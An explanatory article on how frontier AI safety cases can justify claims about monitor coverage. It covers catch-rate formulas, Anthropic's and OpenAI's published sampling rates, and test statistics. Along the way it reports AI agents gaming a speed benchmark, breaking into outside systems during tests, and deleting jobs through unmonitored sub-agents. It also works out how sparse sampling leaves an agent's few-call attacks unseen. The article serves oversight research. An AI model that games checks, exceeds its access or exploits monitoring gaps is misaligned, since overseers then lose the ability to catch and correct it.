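# What a frontier AI safety case can claim about the coverage of its monitors

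## What does a safety case claim when it relies on a monitor?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write them to justify decisions such as whether to build or license a system. Researchers, governments and AI companies are now adapting the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Developers run many of these systems as agents, which work through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files and browsing the web with little human attention. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will behave as intended, so developers also run monitors. A monitor is a system, often an AI model itself, that reads another AI's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags suspected failures.

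When a safety case depends on a monitor, the developer has to state how much the monitor catches, which is usually called "coverage". The term has at least five meanings, and a monitor can do well on one and badly on another.

### From an agent's action to a person's decision

Monitors differ in what they read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the common arrangement, in which a large language model reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. An action is typically a tool call, which is an instruction the agent sends to other software, such as a command to delete a file. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and it can reveal an intention that the actions leave ambiguous. In *Monitoring Monitorability*,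 OpenAI researchers found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform monitors with access only to actions. But the chain of thought can be incomplete. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) cites experiments in which considerations that the model never wrote down determined its answer.

Monitors also differ in timing. A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. An offline monitor reviews actions after the agent has carried them out, so it can only trigger a clean-up or prevent the next step. For example, it may detect that an agent has copied a secret file to an outside server, but it can't undo the leak. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers of defence.

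OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation) followed by a human response. In an invented example of a similar system, each layer passes on only what it flags as suspicious. An agent asked to make some code run faster edits the script that measures the speed so that it reports a better time. The probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal numerical states, give the session a high score. The reviewer, a second AI model, reads the transcript and judges the edit to be deliberate. The investigative agent checks the context, such as whether the user had asked for a change to the script. After further automated investigation, the case goes to a person, who can dismiss it, ask the user about it, or stop the run and undo the edit.

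The failure can go unnoticed at any of these handovers. The probe's score may fall just below the threshold, or the person may have forty alerts to review that day and close this one after a glance. Either way, the developer's records show no incident, just as they would if the agent had behaved well.

### What turns a monitor's record into a safety case

A UK Ministry of Defence standard, which AISI took as its starting point for work on AI, requires a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's example, the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the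 system meets the objectives. Evidence, such as test results or an outside team's report, supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including who may use the system and which safeguards are running.

Two of their rules apply to monitors. First, a safety case must make claims about outcomes, not just describe good practice. "We run a monitor on our agents" is therefore not enough, but a developer could claim that "our monitor and its reviewers catch at least this share of attempts to tamper with evaluations", which evidence could show to be false. Second, reviewers assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument changes their minds, so a developer cannot point to the absence of known misses and leave it to critics to find some.

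The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a monitor, an AI assistant that flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. It appears under scope, as part of how the company deploys the model. The argument relies on tests showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and those tests would support the conclusion equally well if the assistant missed half the violations it read. A monitor's performance matters to the argument only when the developer can no longer claim that the model lacks those capabilities.

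### Where a monitor enters the argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, and much later work uses this scheme. One kind, the inability argument, is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. This has to be true even of a model on an unmonitored server, so a monitor contributes nothing to the argument.

A monitor fits most naturally into a control argument, which is the argument that the measures around an AI prevent harm even if the AI would be dangerous without them. Clymer and colleagues build this argument on the claims that the measures restrict the AI and that neither the AI nor its users can get around them to cause an unacceptable outcome. To be conservative, they assume that some models and users pursue the best strategy available to them. A red team, which deliberately searches for failures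 that the safeguards do not catch, then tries to list these strategies and show that none succeeds.

That assumption makes the coverage claim much more demanding. A detection rate averaged over ordinary misbehaviour does not support a control argument on its own, because a model trying to cause harm would not pick its attacks at random. What counts is the rate for the attacks it would choose. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a study of AI systems that manipulate people, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025)

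 points to a limit of this method: the argument assumes that the red team's attacks are at least as strong as the system's own, and this becomes hard to justify once the system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts.

In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that the AI could cause serious harm but reliably does not. The monitor is used to measure how the model behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal deployment among the company's ways of doing this, and Schulz describes a version in which testers search a model's chain of thought for misaligned tendencies before release. If they find none, that is evidence that the model is trustworthy. But a monitor may flag little either because the model behaves well or because the monitor misses bad behaviour, so this argument needs a known detection rate as much as a control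 argument does.

Deference, the last of the four, means relying on credible AI advisors that judge the system safe. A developer can come to rely on deference without intending to. Schulz considers models whose reasoning text other AI systems can follow but people cannot. People could then no longer check the monitor's verdicts against the transcript, so the developer's control argument would depend on trusting an AI's judgment.

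Real cases will probably mix the kinds. Schulz proposes a two-part argument, using the example of self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of the developer's servers). First, tests show that the model cannot self-exfiltrate without writing out its reasoning. Second, a monitor reads that reasoning and flags any attempt to plan an escape. The first part makes the second more useful because it rules out attempts that would leave no trace in the text. Any route to catastrophe that doesn't need readable reasoning requires a separate argument.

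### Five meanings of coverage

The simplest meaning of "coverage" is activity coverage, the share of an AI system's activity that the monitor reads. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, uses the word in roughly this way. Its "coverage" claim is that monitors run across all internal deployment contexts. Whether a monitor would detect a rogue agent falls under a separate claim, called "capability".

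Coverage can also mean the list of failure classes, the kinds of harmful behaviour that the monitor is meant to catch. A monitor instructed to look for tampering with evaluations may have no instructions about agents that hide messages to other agents. A third meaning is the detection rate, which is the share of failures in one class that the monitor flags at the threshold in use, counting only the failures it reads. A fourth is survival, or how many correct flags get through the later filters and human review. The fifth is speed, or whether a flag arrives early enough to prevent the damage.

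OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how far a monitor's detection rate can diverge from its coverage. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The detection rate that OpenAI's monitors had achieved elsewhere was therefore irrelevant. The company then made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. Its classifiers sample every token (the word fragments that a model processes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. This greatly increases how much activity is monitored, but an agent that can issue a command every few seconds could still issue hundreds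 in that time.

The later steps are timed separately. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism at OpenAI that stops a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. That figure does not include the time it takes to raise the alert or for a person to read it.

### The end-to-end catch rate

What matters for safety is the end-to-end catch rate, the share of all failures that the monitor reads and flags, that reach a person, and on which somebody acts in time. For a failure class *k* it is a product of conditional probabilities:

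$$C_k = P(R \mid F_k)\cdot P(D \mid R, F_k)\cdot P(H \mid D, R, F_k)\cdot P(A \mid H, D, R, F_k)$$

Here *F_k* means that a failure of class *k* has occurred. The first factor is the probability that the monitor reads the activity containing the failure (*R*). The second is the detection rate, which is the probability that the monitor flags the failure (*D*) given that it has read that activity. The third is the probability that the flag passes the later filters and reaches a person (*H*). The last is the probability that this person recognises the failure and acts before the harm is done (*A*). For a monitor that blocks actions automatically, a single factor replaces the last two, the probability that a flag stops the action.

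The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not assume that the steps are independent. However, every factor must describe the same failures in the same setting. Multiplying a detection rate from a laboratory test by a review rate from last month's ordinary alerts may not give the actual catch rate for any set of failures.

None of the four factors can exceed one, so their product can't exceed any of them. A developer who reports only a high detection rate has therefore shown only an upper limit on how well the whole arrangement works. To claim that the arrangement catches at least a given share of failures, the developer needs a lower limit on each of the four factors.

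The first factor is also easy to confuse with activity coverage, which is the share of all activity that the monitor reads. The factor itself is the share of failures that occur within the activity it reads. The two are equal if failures are equally common in the read and unread activity. They differ if the unread activity includes the riskiest work, or if an agent can tell when it is not being monitored.

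Improving one factor can also worsen another. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises the detection rate but sends more false alarms to the reviewers, who then have less time for each flag.

The failure classes enter through the index *k*. An overall rate is a weighted sum,

$$C = \sum_k w_k\, C_k$$

where *w_k* is the share of all failures that belong to class *k*. The sum has to run over every class that occurs, including classes missing from the developer's list, and the weights are usually unknown. A rate for one named class is for this reason much easier to defend than a rate for "misbehaviour".

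### How far developers have got

No frontier developer has a settled method for writing these arguments. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) says that full and correct safety cases were not yet possible when it was written. The open problems it lists include how to word the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) describes the debate on frontier AI safety cases as still nascent.

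That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but for now OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

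The guidelines are more concrete about procedure. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, reports that they call for monitoring with high recall (another name for the detection rate) on known types of misalignment. The training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline. A second team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissent report. Senior leaders then review the report, and any of them can veto the run. These rules address the detection rate and the speed of response. Restricting the monitoring rule to known types is sensible, but a developer could follow it exactly and still have no claim about an unfamiliar kind of failure.

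Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, organises its risk reports as numbered claims, which makes it easier for critics to say which step they dispute. monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside assessors to test such claims from inside the company. One of the six claims they list is that the monitors themselves are trusted, which the formula leaves implicit.

Most of the numbers that developers publish are about detection. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) explains that a developer usually has no real examples of harmful agent activity before deployment, so it tests the monitor on fabricated transcripts of an agent causing harm. These tests can provide evidence for the second factor of the formula, but evidence for the first has to come from the developer's own records of which activity its monitors read.

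## How much of an AI system's activity do developers' monitors see?

Outsiders can rarely estimate the first factor of the end-to-end catch rate, the probability that a monitor reads the activity in which a failure occurs. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. The centre's researchers knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about offline monitoring. Both have given percentages, ranging from 0.02% to 100%, but the figures use different denominators.

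### Anthropic's sampling rates

The most detailed account is in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to July 15. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its description of two offline monitors. The first runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only completions (the text a model produces in response to a request), and only when the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it writes out its reasoning first. The second runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, which for an agent normally includes its instructions and the results of earlier steps. How much each monitor reads depends partly on the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by carrying out its tool calls and returning the results.

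| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have an impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
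| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt and completion | All |

(An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model.)

The "all" in the first row applies only to one kind of completion, made through the most popular software by what Anthropic calls "most internal users". Completions from other employees, or from agents on unusual scaffolds, are monitored at a lower rate or not at all. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring, although it logs most of that traffic.

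Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. An agent may be able to work out that a whole category of activity goes unread, whereas it can't know whether a random sample will include its next action. thezvi objects in particular to excluding steps that contain no tool call, and proposes instead that every output have a small random chance of review. A model could use the excluded steps to plan or to persuade a user. The 0.02% rate comes close to thezvi's proposal, but Anthropic does not apply it consistently.

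The rows overlap, so adding them up would not give a valid total. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that roughly half of the tokens in agent scaffolds reach the second monitor at some point, although the highest sampling rate for that monitor is 25%. This is probably because an agent's prompt repeats the earlier steps of its task, so one sampled call includes many older tokens. The flagged completions in the last row add more. Both figures can therefore be right, since the 25% is a share of calls and the half is a share of tokens.

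Far fewer cases reach people. A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers then read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) a week, or about 2,600 a year. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, according to thezvi, but in two of Anthropic's test cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Even in traffic that the monitor reads in full, it can therefore flag a failure that no person ever sees.

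These rates were soon out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on August 31 that the company had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", but gave no new sampling rates. "Most other forms" refers to kinds of use, so a developer could cover nine kinds out of ten and still miss the one that generates the most traffic. According to the same announcement, the largest omission until then had been evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

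### OpenAI's 99.9%

OpenAI's best-known coverage figure is much higher. In March 2026 the company stated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was outside its monitoring, mainly traffic from bespoke or local setups. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviews sessions after they end, reading both the agent's tool use and its reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. It is therefore an offline monitor for standard internal deployments.

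The March figure of 99.9% is a share of internal coding activity only. It excludes training runs, safety evaluations and customers' use of the models. Several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face that summer during a cybersecurity test, and at least one of them was running without monitoring. The break-in doesn't contradict the March figure, which doesn't cover such tests, but anyone who took 99.9% to apply to OpenAI's models in general would have been misled.

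Later estimates of monitoring coverage at OpenAI depend heavily on the choice of denominator. In 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found previously unknown gaps in the monitoring at both Anthropic (METR, 2026) and OpenAI (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI says it has since patched the gaps that affected its production safeguards. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had not checked the patches. METR also did not establish how much OpenAI's monitoring system covered after the company expanded it.

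The exercise at OpenAI included estimating the monitored share as of July 21, and *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the results. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 99.2% of internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, a more general interface, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

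The Codex figure leaves out 0.8%, at least eight times the share OpenAI gave in March. The difference could come from changes over those four months, a different way of counting, or an error in one of the numbers. "Eligible" is also weaker than "monitored", because it refers to traffic that the monitor could receive. If a developer samples the eligible traffic, the monitor reads only part of it.

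### From a share of activity to a share of failures

All these percentages are shares of activity, whereas a safety case needs the share of failures that the monitor reads. A short calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Let *c* be the activity coverage, and suppose that failures are *r* times as frequent in unread activity as in the same amount of read activity. In *N* units of activity, with a failure rate of *f* in the read part, the monitor reads *cNf* failures and misses *(1−c)Nrf*. The share it reads is therefore

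$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{c}{c + r(1-c)}$$

With activity coverage *c* at 99.9%, the monitor would read a large share of failures even under fairly pessimistic assumptions. The share would fall to 91% if failures were 100 times as frequent in the unread activity as in the read activity, and to 50% if they were 1,000 times as frequent. It would fall much faster at the lower coverage estimated for the Responses API. If failures were ten times as frequent in the unread activity, the monitor would read 61% of them at 94% coverage and only 23% at 75%.

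Nobody has published a value for *r*, and it seems hard to measure while the unread activity stays unread. One reason to think it is above one is that OpenAI's remaining traffic came mostly from bespoke and local setups, which people tend to build for work that the standard tools don't support. If an agent can tell where the monitor is absent and wants to avoid it, *r* has no obvious upper limit. In an ordinary month, when failures are accidents and overeager shortcuts, *r* may be close to one. A developer who reports activity coverage as the share of failures read is assuming that *r* equals one, and should state and defend that assumption in the safety case.

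### What a sample is likely to include

Sampling adds a second loss inside the activity that a monitor nominally covers. Suppose that the monitor picks each call independently with probability *s*, and that an agent makes *k* harmful calls. The chance that the monitor skips any one of them is 1−*s*, so the chance that it skips all of them is that number multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of reading at least one is

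$$1-(1-s)^k$$

At the 0.2% rate, the monitor has about a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten harmful calls. The agent would have to make about 346 harmful calls for that chance to reach 50%. The table uses the same formula for Anthropic's other rates, with the number of calls rounded up.

| Sampling rate | Chance of reading at least one of 10 harmful calls | Calls needed for at least a 50% chance | Calls needed for at least a 95% chance |
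|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 3 | 11 |
| 5% | 40% | 14 | 59 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 3,466 | 14,978 |

These are the chances that the monitor reads a harmful call, but it must also recognise the call as harmful. If the monitor flags each harmful call it reads with probability *d*, independently of the others, then *sd* replaces *s* in the formula. At a 0.2% sampling rate and a 50% detection rate, it takes about 693 harmful calls, instead of 346, to reach an even chance of at least one flag. (Estimating *d* from planted attacks is a separate problem.) Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a monitor that misses one harmful call will often miss the next for the same reason.

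The formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because it treats each call as a separate document, while Anthropic's second monitor also reads the prompt. If the prompt repeats everything the agent has done so far, the monitor can see a harmful call by sampling any later call in the same task. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a harmful call followed by 99 others has about an 18% chance of appearing in the sample, compared with 0.2% if it is the last call in the task. Reading the prompt helps most when the harm comes early in a long task, provided that the scaffold keeps old steps in the prompt and the monitor notices one bad action in a long history.

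A developer could also sample whole episodes, reading every call in 0.2% of tasks and none in the others, for about the same amount of reading. If all *k* harmful calls belong to one episode, the chance of reading any of them is *s*, however large *k* is. For an episode with 346 harmful calls, that chance is 0.2%, compared with about 50% under call-by-call sampling. If the harmful calls are spread over *m* episodes, the chance is 1−(1−*s*)^*m*, which depends on the number of episodes rather than the number of calls.

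A monitor that reads whole episodes sees each call in context. An agent might open a file of passwords in one step and contact an outside server forty steps later. Both calls could be a normal part of its task, and either would probably look harmless alone. Suppose an episode contains ten harmful calls, and the monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each one in isolation and an 80% chance of flagging the full episode. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, sampling by call then raises a flag in about 0.02% of such episodes, and sampling by episode in 0.16%. For small sampling rates, sampling by episode flags more of these episodes whenever the detection rate on the full episode is more than *k* times the detection rate on a single call, where *k* is the number of harmful calls in the episode. A published sampling rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states whether it samples calls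 or episodes.

Sampling at a low rate can still detect frequent misbehavior. Suppose that a company's agents commit some minor form of cheating in 5,000 separate calls a month. A 0.2% sample would include about ten of those calls, and almost certainly at least one, so the company would learn that the cheating happens and could estimate how common it is. A trustworthiness argument needs this kind of evidence. A control argument, however, has to cover a single attack that an agent chooses to make, perhaps in only three or four calls, and a 0.2% sample would miss all of them about 99% of the time.

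### Three tests of completeness

Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how activity can escape a monitor that nominally covers it. They are better documented than any comparable incidents because Anthropic chose to publish them. Its disclosures are not evidence that other developers have had fewer.

The largest gap in coverage concerned classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors who supplied human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. One software setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would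 have flagged.

The contractors' exchanges produced no flags during those eleven months, but perfect behaviour would have produced none either. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs a record that the classifier ran on each exchange, separate from the record of what it flagged. Comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier runs would have exposed the problem on the first day. Anthropic's February risk assessment, a separate check, also did not cover the contractor pipeline, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document.

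Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had retained. According to ai.rud.is, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of authorised testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that real progress towards a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks. In the sampling formula, this would make *k* large and give even an imperfect review many chances to notice. thezvi disagrees because a would-be attacker may lack only one specific piece of knowledge, which a single exchange could supply. The review is therefore much less reassuring about single questions than about long campaigns.

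In the second incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's use of AI or cover it with offline monitoring, so there was nothing to review. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and these were not monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and people discovered the agents because of the damage.

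Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but without a log it cannot confirm this or confidently rule out something worse. The missing log also meant that the company got no warning. ai.rud.is notes that new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the lapse in permissions. However, when the Risk Report appeared, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. The known incidents from unmonitored activity are likely to be the conspicuous ones, such as mass deletion. If the same agents had quietly copied a file, probably nobody would have noticed.

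After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic attempted a complete search, reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

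The 141,006 transcripts that Anthropic reviewed did not cover every run with internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. A more careful reading of the original transcripts could not have found this incident, because it was not in them. Before the discovery, Anthropic could have sincerely but wrongly claimed to have reviewed every run with internet access.

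Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. The new set included non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

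This is much stronger evidence than the first review, mainly because the company no longer had to guess correctly which evaluations had internet access. But Claude reviewed only the 2%, so the conclusion for the other 98% depends on the first scan. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but limited check on that scan, because its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. The search also could not cover transcripts that Anthropic did not hold. The UK's AISI had reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the Risk Report.

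### What a complete inventory contains

A developer can say "all activity is monitored" only if it has an inventory of every place where its models run. The three incidents involved many of the entries that a first draft would probably omit: contractors' platforms, employees exempt from logging, agents started by other agents, and evaluations, including those run by outside organisations. Training runs and local setups also belong in the inventory. Standard coding tools, which have the highest published percentages, are probably the easiest entry to get right.

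The inventory has to give the volume of activity for each entry, in the same unit throughout, because tokens, calls and episodes give different percentages. Anthropic's figure, for example, is 25% of calls but half of tokens. The inventory also has to state what share the monitor reads, whether it reads prompts or only completions, and which categories the developer leaves out. Because the contractor gap came from a single setting, the inventory should record who can switch the monitor off for that entry and whether doing so raises an alarm elsewhere. It should also record the dates when the monitor was running, since one that runs today may not have run last winter.

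Logging needs a separate column because a developer can still go back and read activity it has logged, which closes the gap at least for harms that take time to unfold. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts months after the event because it had kept them, whereas the agents that deleted the jobs left no monitoring record. Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything" in its AI development by the time its models can automate much of AI research. As quoted by thezvi, this means keeping central logs of "all critical AI development activities" and using AI to analyse them. Anthropic would then also need an inventory of which activities count as critical.

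The hardest requirement is a total that comes from outside the monitoring system. A monitor's logs contain only the traffic it received, so coverage calculated from those logs alone will always be 100%. One possible source for the total is the servers that run the models, which can count every token they produce. In a hypothetical week, the servers produce 1,000 billion tokens and the monitors record receiving 970 billion. The developer then knows that 3% is missing and can keep looking until it has traced the remainder to named entries.

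Anthropic's report describes eight routes to catastrophe. In one, a model keeps running inside the company without authorisation. No list of approved deployments would include that model, but it would use the company's own hardware, so a count of computing work could reveal it if the model had not tampered with the count. In another, a model copies itself out of the company and runs on someone else's machines, so its activity would not appear in any record that the developer keeps. "All activity" can therefore mean, at most, all activity on hardware and accounts that the developer controls.

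If Anthropic applied its 0.02% sample consistently to everything, it could truthfully say that all its traffic was "subject to monitoring", even though the monitor might leave 99.98% of some traffic unread. To support the stronger claim that all traffic was read, the inventory has to show that every entry was read in full and leave no unexplained remainder against the independent total. No published figure from either company meets that standard. Until one does, an accurate report would give the share read at each entry and the amount of activity still unaccounted for.

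## What does a test with few or no misses prove?

Developers usually estimate a monitor's detection rate with planted attacks, which are transcripts or tasks built to contain a failure. Even if the monitor flags every one, its true miss rate (one minus the detection rate) can be above zero. How high it could plausibly be depends mainly on the number of tests.

### The bound after a clean test

Suppose that a monitor misses a share *p* of failures, and that a developer tests it on *n* independent ones. The monitor flags each with probability 1−*p*, so it flags all of them with probability (1−*p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound, *U*, is the miss rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

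$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and because ln(1−*U*) is close to −*U* when *U* is small. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 tests without a miss, the exact bound is 0.99%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means there would be at most a 5% chance of a clean result if the true miss rate were above the bound. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which also requires a prior, a judgment made before the test about how likely different rates are.

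If the prior treats all miss rates as equally likely, the bound hardly changes, but after 300 clean tests, the chance that the next 300 will also be clean is only about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for running time: a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

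When the monitor misses *k* of the *n* failures, the bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer misses would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

This is the upper end of the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k*+1 and *n*−*k*, which is the form most software uses.

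| Tests | No misses | One miss | Five misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 31.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |

One miss in a large test raises the bound on the miss rate by a little under 60%, so a developer may still be able to make the claim. To get the bound below 1%, the developer needs 299 test cases with no misses, 473 with one or 1,049 with five. A good monitor is more likely to pass the largest of these tests than the smallest. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, it has only a 22% chance of no misses in 299 cases, but about a 57% chance of five or fewer in 1,049.

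The more familiar "plus or minus" error bars fail here because they rely on a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that these error bars shrink to zero width on a perfect score, as if 30 clean tests proved that the monitor never misses. Bowyer et al. prefer alternatives that are slightly narrower than the exact interval, which they consider too wide in practice. For a safety claim, the exact interval's extra width at least errs on the side of caution.

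A safety case also needs to state the confidence level of its bound. For a clean run of 300, *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists a bound of 0.8% at 90% confidence. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for the same data would be 1.2%.

### When the bound is wrong, and in which direction

The formula treats the test cases as random draws from the failures that will occur in use. If real failures are harder to spot, the true miss rate can exceed the bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that without some assumption linking the test to deployment, a clean result places no upper limit on the miss rate in deployment. For example, the tests might leave out a kind of attack that makes up 10% of real failures and that the monitor always misses. A clean run of 300 would still give a bound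 of 1%, although the true miss rate is at least 10%. Planted attacks that are harder to spot than real failures make the bound too high, which is the safer error. The test cases can vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard ones matches the real mix.

The monitor and its threshold also have to stay fixed. If the developer rewrites the monitor's prompt after the test, the old bound doesn't apply to the new version, which may be better or worse. Retesting a repaired monitor on the same attacks is especially misleading. Suppose the monitor misses one of 300 attacks, and the developer adjusts the prompt until it catches that attack, reruns the same 300 and reports no misses. The reported bound drops from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the rerun mostly shows that the repair works on the case it was written for. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and they see no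 way to rule this out except a long period of further testing without failures.

A similar problem arises when a developer tries many prompts on the same attacks and keeps the best, since the winner may just have been lucky. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, divides the permitted 5% chance of wrongly certifying a rule by 315 to allow for all the rules it compares. Certifying an error rate below 5% then takes 171 error-free cases, compared with 59 for a single rule chosen in advance. For a 1% target, the same correction would raise the number from 299 to 871. The developer can avoid needing the extra cases by choosing the prompt on one set of attacks and testing it on another.

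Wrong labels can make the bound too high or too low. If a planted attack misfires and the transcript contains nothing harmful, the test wrongly counts a miss when the monitor correctly ignores it, and the bound comes out too high. The opposite error is more tempting. After a miss, the team rereads the transcript and decides that it wasn't really a failure, but nobody rereads the 299 that the monitor caught. Discarding that one miss lowers the bound from 1.6% to 1.0%. Labels that depend on the monitor are useless for bounding its miss rate. If people read only the transcripts it flags, they will record no misses, however many there are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects whenever a trial reports none.

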